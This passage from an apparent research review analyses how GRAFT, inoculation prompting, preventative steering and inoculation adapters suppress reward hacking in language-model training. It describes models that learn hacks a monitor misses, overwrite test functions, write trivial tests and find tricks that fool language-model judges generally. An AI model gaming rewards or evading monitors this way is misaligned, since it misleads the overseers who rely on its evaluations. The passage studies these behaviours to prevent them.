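A model that already earns the reward by writing trivial tests has little to gain from deleting the number check. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration. They think it explains the Countdown-Code result, where the full model learned to write trivial tests and no other kind of hack spread.

This displacement works only if the full model generates the rollouts. The ablated model lacks the module that learned to write trivial tests, so its rollouts would contain too few such tests to displace anything.

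The effect seems too weak to be the whole explanation. GRAFT leaves flagged answers out of the baseline, so at a solve rate of 60%, the unscaled advantage of a deleted check stays at 0.40 even when 38% of rollouts contain trivial tests. Under GRPO's ordinary baseline, it would fall to 0.25. With GRAFT, trivial tests only make deleted checks less frequent. If trivial tests rise from 2% to 38% of rollouts and displace all other answers evenly, deleted checks fall from 1.6% to 1.0%. The model's progress on the task probably helped too, since at a solve rate of 80% the advantage of a deleted check is only 0.20.

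#### Inoculation

GRAFT computes the loss with both modules switched on. If the removable module has learned a general tendency to hack, the full model may give a deleted number check a high probability, and a likely answer causes only a small update. In the earlier model with two options, the gradient of a hack's log probability is $1-h$, where $h$ is the hack rate, so it is 0.98 at a rate of 2% and 0.10 at 90%. If the loss were computed with the removable module off, the hack would be unlikely again, and the kept module would receive the large update.

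When the full model also generates the rollouts, a hack appears more often as it becomes more likely, so the small gradient does not slow the spread of hacks at first. The total gradient towards the hack is proportional to $h(1-h)$, where $h$ is the fraction of rollouts that are hacks, and it rises until that fraction reaches half. The benefit comes later, when the hack is nearly certain and training has little left to reinforce. By then, the removable module has already supplied part of the increase in the hack's probability.

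For example, suppose training raises the log-odds of a hack from −4 (a 2% rate) to +4 (a 98% rate). If all 8 points come from the kept module, the model still hacks 98% of the time after the removable module is ablated. If 6 points come from the removable module and 2 from the kept module, the ablated model hacks 12% of the time.

#### Absorption

The removable module may also account for more than half of each update's effect. Suppose each module has one internal feature that becomes active before a hack, and training adjusts how strongly that feature promotes the hack. The effect of an update through each module is then proportional to the square of its feature's activation. If the two activations are equal, each module accounts for half of the effect. If flagged hacks have made the removable module's activation three times as large, the kept module accounts for a tenth.

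Absorption also requires updating the full model, since the removable module has no gradient when it is off.

The evidence for absorption is weak. *Beyond Data Filtering* found signs of it in language models trained on partly labelled text. But GRAFT's exploratory runs found similar gradient sizes, which support its doubling of flagged gradients and count against absorption. If the removable module took 90% of each update, doubling would make the full model learn flagged hacks 1.8 times as fast as undetected ones.

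#### What each combination allows

| Rollouts from | Update to | Crowding out | Inoculation | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Full model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full model | Ablated model | Yes | No | No |
| Ablated model | Full model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ablated model | Ablated model | No | No | No |

The two off-policy rows describe training without importance weights. With exact weights, the average update would match the one from the updated policy's own rollouts. This would undo crowding out in the second row and reproduce its effect in the third.

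Anchor steps use the combination in the last row, which has none of these protections, so they need tasks without loopholes or a penalty for flagged hacks.

### Results in the six toy environments

The toy environments give the broadest evidence on undetected hacks. In each one, the wording of a hack determines whether the monitor catches it.

| Environment | Task | Hack | What the monitor misses | Starting hack rate | Starting rate of undetected hacks |
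|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat_extra | Repeat a phrase once | Repeat it more often | Repeats with other words in between | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| addition | Add two three-digit numbers | Add intensifiers | Hacks without "indeed" | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| sort | Sort a list | Copy the list | Copies with commas or other text in between | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| object_qa | Answer questions about objects | Add intensifiers | Hacks that use only "indeed" | 8.0% | 6.4% |
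| cities_qa | Name a city's country | Add intensifiers | Hacks without "indeed" | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| persona_qa | Answer questions about objects for different people | Add flattering words | Hacks without "beautiful" | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Ward and colleagues found that reward penalties and filtering both nearly eliminated detected hacks, but the trained models still hacked often, almost exclusively in undetected forms. GRAFT's full model also learned to hack but did not come to favour the undetected forms, and its ablated model hacked least.

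In some of these environments, the full model wrote undetected hacks throughout training, so crowding out cannot explain why the ablated model did not learn them. Inoculation, absorption or the penalised anchor steps must have contributed. The anchor penalty is unlikely to be the main cause, because it applies only to flagged hacks and hacking stayed about as low on average without anchor steps.

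Ward and colleagues chose these environments because penalties fail in them, but they did not tune the blind spots to favour GRAFT.

#### Why filtering and extra monitors may not be enough

Filtering can fail even with a perfect monitor. The December 2025 post *Steering RL Training* tested filtering on Qwen3-4B with the test-overwriting loophole mentioned earlier. Filtering out every true hack still left a hack rate of 0.9%, compared with almost zero before training. Some rollouts solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the function. These did not count as hacks, so they stayed in training and became more common. GRAFT would have the same weakness, because such rollouts would update the kept module.

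Checking the finished model with a different monitor may not reveal the problem either. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one language model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The models had apparently found tricks that work on judges in general.

#### Swapping what the monitor catches

GRAFT clearly failed in one variation of the addition task. In this task, the model earns a bonus for using intensifiers when the sum is above 1,000, and the monitor normally flags "indeed". When Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap left hacking near zero in cities_qa and persona_qa.

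They attribute this to the substantial share of hacks that remained detectable in `cities_qa` and `persona_qa`. The starting rates support this explanation. If the swap exactly reversed the monitor's verdicts, it would catch about 41% of the starting hacks in `cities_qa`, 67% in `persona_qa` and only 19% in `addition`.

However, the original version of object_qa does not fit the pattern, because GRAFT worked there even though the monitor caught only 20% of the starting hacks. The share that the monitor catches later in training may matter more. Ward and colleagues designed the original environments so that ordinary training would lead to many detectable hacks, and the swap in the addition environment may have reversed this. If so, the monitor would have mostly missed the hack that spread, and with few flagged examples, the removable module would have had little chance to crowd out, inoculate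 against or absorb it.

### How much the monitor can miss

Ward and colleagues also weakened the monitors in the toy environments by making them flag each detectable hack at random, with a probability (the monitor's recall) of 100%, 50%, 25% or 10%. The undetectable hacks remained undetectable, so at 10% recall the monitor in object_qa would have caught only about 2% of all hacks at the start of training.

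A calculation shows what to expect if undetected hacks had no special protection. Suppose a share $d$ of hacks is flagged, and flagged and unflagged hacks teach the same behaviour. Each flagged hack counts 0 in the kept module and 2 in the removable one, while each unflagged hack counts 1 in both. The kept module therefore learns a share $(1-d)/2$ of the hacking. If training raises the log-odds of a hack from −4 to +4, deleting the removable module gives:

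| Share of hacks flagged | Kept module's share of the learning | Ablated model's hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 25% | 12% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 27% |
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

Even with no flags, deleting the removable module lowers the hacking rate from 98% to 50%, because each module learned half of the behaviour. A fall in hacking after deletion is therefore not enough to show that inoculation or absorption occurred. As evidence of either, the ablated model would have to hack less than this kind of calculation predicts.

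GRAFT produced less hacking than reward penalties at every level of recall, though it often did worse on the intended task.

Part of GRAFT's success at low recall could come from the penalty of 2 in the anchor steps, which complicates the comparison. If that penalty relied on the same weakened monitor, a detectable hack would still lose 0.2 on average at 10% recall. In object_qa, that would outweigh the bonus for one intensifier but not the maximum bonus of 0.3. At 25% recall, the average loss would be 0.5, more than any hack could gain.

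The random misses also make the test easier than it sounds, because they leave the model no pattern to exploit. Wong and colleagues estimated that, with a monitor that was wrong at random 10% of the time, a hack would earn 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The swapped monitor in addition, by contrast, probably missed the same kind of hack repeatedly.

### Training on transcripts that neither model wrote

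Crowding out is impossible when the training data is fixed in advance. The supervised experiment with Qwen3-32B tested GRAFT in this setting, using transcripts from Terminal Wrench, a collection of coding tasks with exploitable graders and records of leading language models attempting them.

Half of the training transcripts contained reward hacks. Ward and colleagues labelled a random 20% of these, or 10% of all the data, and used the labelled transcripts to update only the removable module. They used almost all the other transcripts, including the unlabelled hacks, to update both modules. This simulates a monitor that has no false positives but misses 80% of the hacks.

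The trained models attempted 99 tasks that were not in the training data, with up to 64 turns per task. A solution counted as correct if the task's grader passed it and a language model judge did not label it a hack.

#### When a prompt asks for hacks

In one version of the test, a prompt told the model to pass the grader without solving the task in the intended way. GRAFT's model never hacked under this prompt, while the untrained model hacked on roughly 30% of tasks. A model trained with oracle filtering, which removes every transcript that contains a hack, hacked about as often as the untrained one, and its rate of correct solutions was no higher than GRAFT's. Ward and colleagues read the transcripts and found that GRAFT's model made no attempt to hack and always tried to solve the task honestly.

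Without routing, the model hacked on roughly 80% of tasks after deletion, so the labels made a large difference even though they covered only a fifth of the hacks.

Zero hacks in 99 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and each method had only one training run. Ward and colleagues also note that developers may not want a model that ignores an instruction to hack. They treat the result as evidence that GRAFT can strongly suppress a tendency.

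#### Without the prompt

Without this prompt, only two methods produced hacks on roughly 5% of tasks or more: ordinary training on all the data, and filtering out only the labelled hacks. GRAFT without routing stayed below 5% and solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT with routing. Routing clearly mattered when the model was prompted to hack, but the experiment is too small to show whether it helps in ordinary use.

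#### What this implies about the mechanisms

The result shows that GRAFT can suppress unlabelled hacks without crowding them out. Either inoculation or absorption could be responsible, or both.

GRAFT worked better than training the removable module first and then freezing it. This favours absorption, because a frozen module can inoculate the kept module but cannot absorb anything new. But GRAFT's module also learned from the unlabelled hacks, which were four times as numerous as the labelled ones. It may have become better at predicting hacks, which would also make it better at inoculation.

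The data may also have made the two behaviours unusually easy to separate. The hacking transcripts came from models told to hack, and the honest ones from models without that instruction. Ward and colleagues removed the instruction before training, but its influence could remain in the reasoning and style of the transcripts. The removable module might have learned these signs along with the hacks. In reinforcement learning, one model writes both kinds of answer to the same prompts, so the module would be less able to rely on this shortcut.

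### Prompts, vectors and adapters that developers remove after training

Inoculation prompting, preventative steering and a related method that uses adapters offer further evidence about inoculation, but they differ in whether the added prompt, steering vector or adapter affects the rollouts.

| Method | What developers add | Used during sampling? | Used during the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT, target-task steps | A module that learns from hacks during the same run | Yes | Yes |
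| Inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning | A prompt that permits or requests hacks | Yes | Yes |
| Preventative steering in reinforcement learning | A fixed vector added to the model's activations | Yes | Yes |
| Inoculation adapters | A frozen adapter trained earlier on the unwanted behaviour | No, the data is fixed | Yes |

Recontextualization, by contrast, adds its prompt only during the update.

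#### Inoculation prompting

Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. Khalifa and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt nearly eliminated hacking in Countdown-Code once they removed the prompt, but honest performance fell early in training and only partly recovered. The inoculation prompt did less well in the main experiment of Ward and colleagues, which used a different model. That model also hacked on about 6% of HumanEval problems and 25% of LeetCode problems, compared with about 1% and 10% for GRAFT. *Steering RL Training* reports modest protection that varied widely between runs.

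Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, also trained Qwen3-4B with the test-overwriting loophole. They then measured hacking under four different system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message:

| Prompt during testing | Ordinary GRPO | Inoculation prompting | Persona-preserving regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 49.8% | 42.7% | 0.2% |
| None | 41.8% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
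| Helpful assistant | 54.7% | 45.1% | 0.0% |
| Instruction not to hack | 53.6% | 39.1% | 0.0% |

Inoculation prompting reduced hacking under every prompt, but never to a low level. Accuracy was 37.8% to 40.0%, compared with 43.3% to 45.4% for ordinary GRPO, so most of the benefit of training disappeared.

The log-odds example suggests why the protection is often partial. If the prompt supplies 6 of the 8 points, the model learns only the other 2 and hacks 12% of the time without the prompt. If the prompt supplies only 2 points, the model learns the other 6 and hacks 88% of the time without it. A weak prompt may do harm, because it makes hacks common enough for training to reinforce them sooner. A strong prompt leaves few honest answers to learn from, which could explain the lost accuracy.

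It is hard to know in advance whether a prompt is strong enough. Anthropic found only a noisy relationship between how often a prompt elicits a behaviour and how well it protects against that behaviour later. Longer training also weakened this protection in some cases.

The last column of the table shows a method that doesn't add a removable module. Zhao and colleagues trained the model with the programmer prompt and penalised it for departing from the starting model's behaviour when there was no system prompt. They calculated the penalty on answers the current model wrote without the prompt. These answers play a similar role to GRAFT's anchor rollouts, because they test the model in a setting other than the one where it earns its reward. The method kept most of the accuracy gain and did not use a monitor. But the starting model in this experiment never hacked, so the penalty would probably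 help less in Countdown-Code, where the starting model already hacks.

Kohonen argues that developers should use inoculation prompting mainly to stop misbehaviour from generalising, not to prevent reward hacking. A model trained with it can continue to hack in training without becoming deceptive or harmful elsewhere. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the risk reports for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview describe how inoculation prompting was used in training both models.

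#### Preventative steering

For preventative steering, Ward and colleagues calculated the vector by subtracting the model's average activations on honest rollouts from its average activations on hacks. They added it at the layer where it caused the most hacking.

The method did badly outside Countdown-Code. The trained model hacked on about 18% of HumanEval problems and 43% of LeetCode problems. Its task scores also fell from the starting model's 60.5% to 36.3% on HumanEval and from 28.7% to 19.0% on LeetCode.

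A fixed vector pushes the activations in the same direction on every problem, whereas GRAFT's module can respond differently to each input and continues to learn as new hacks appear. This may explain the difference, but preventative steering also used a learning rate three times as high.

#### Inoculation adapters

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) study a method closer to GRAFT. They first train an adapter to produce only the unwanted behaviour, then freeze it and train a second adapter on data that contains both wanted and unwanted behaviour. They then discard the first adapter and deploy the second.

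They tested this with supervised training in nine setups, using models from five families. In one, the training answers were in French but encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, and the aim was to teach the model French without the cipher. The training data contained no plain French, yet with an inoculation adapter the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model could not use the cipher when prompted to.

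On average, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted behaviour more than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did, but it preserved less of the wanted behaviour. The confidence intervals were wide, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Two further results support inoculation as the mechanism. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect, so the adapter has to produce the unwanted behaviour for inoculation to work. In most setups, the trained adapter also lowered the loss at the start of the second stage. The combined model already predicted the data better, which left less for the second adapter to learn.

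Because the training data was fixed, these experiments show only what happens when the addition is present during the update. In reinforcement learning, the frozen adapter could also be active while the model generates rollouts, which would expose the model to more hacks. Riché and colleagues mention a similar risk with inoculation prompts, which can steer exploration towards unwanted strategies.

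Removing parameters may have one advantage over removing a prompt, because a user can accidentally write something similar to an old prompt but cannot restore a deleted module. Riché and colleagues found that, after inoculation prompting, text resembling the training prompt could bring the unwanted behaviour back. Even a prompt that told the model not to be malicious sometimes had this effect. The basic adapter produced no new triggers that they found, although a version that learned when to switch the adapter on produced several. The kept module could still contain hacks that certain prompts bring out, and the Qwen3-32B experiment tested only one such prompt.
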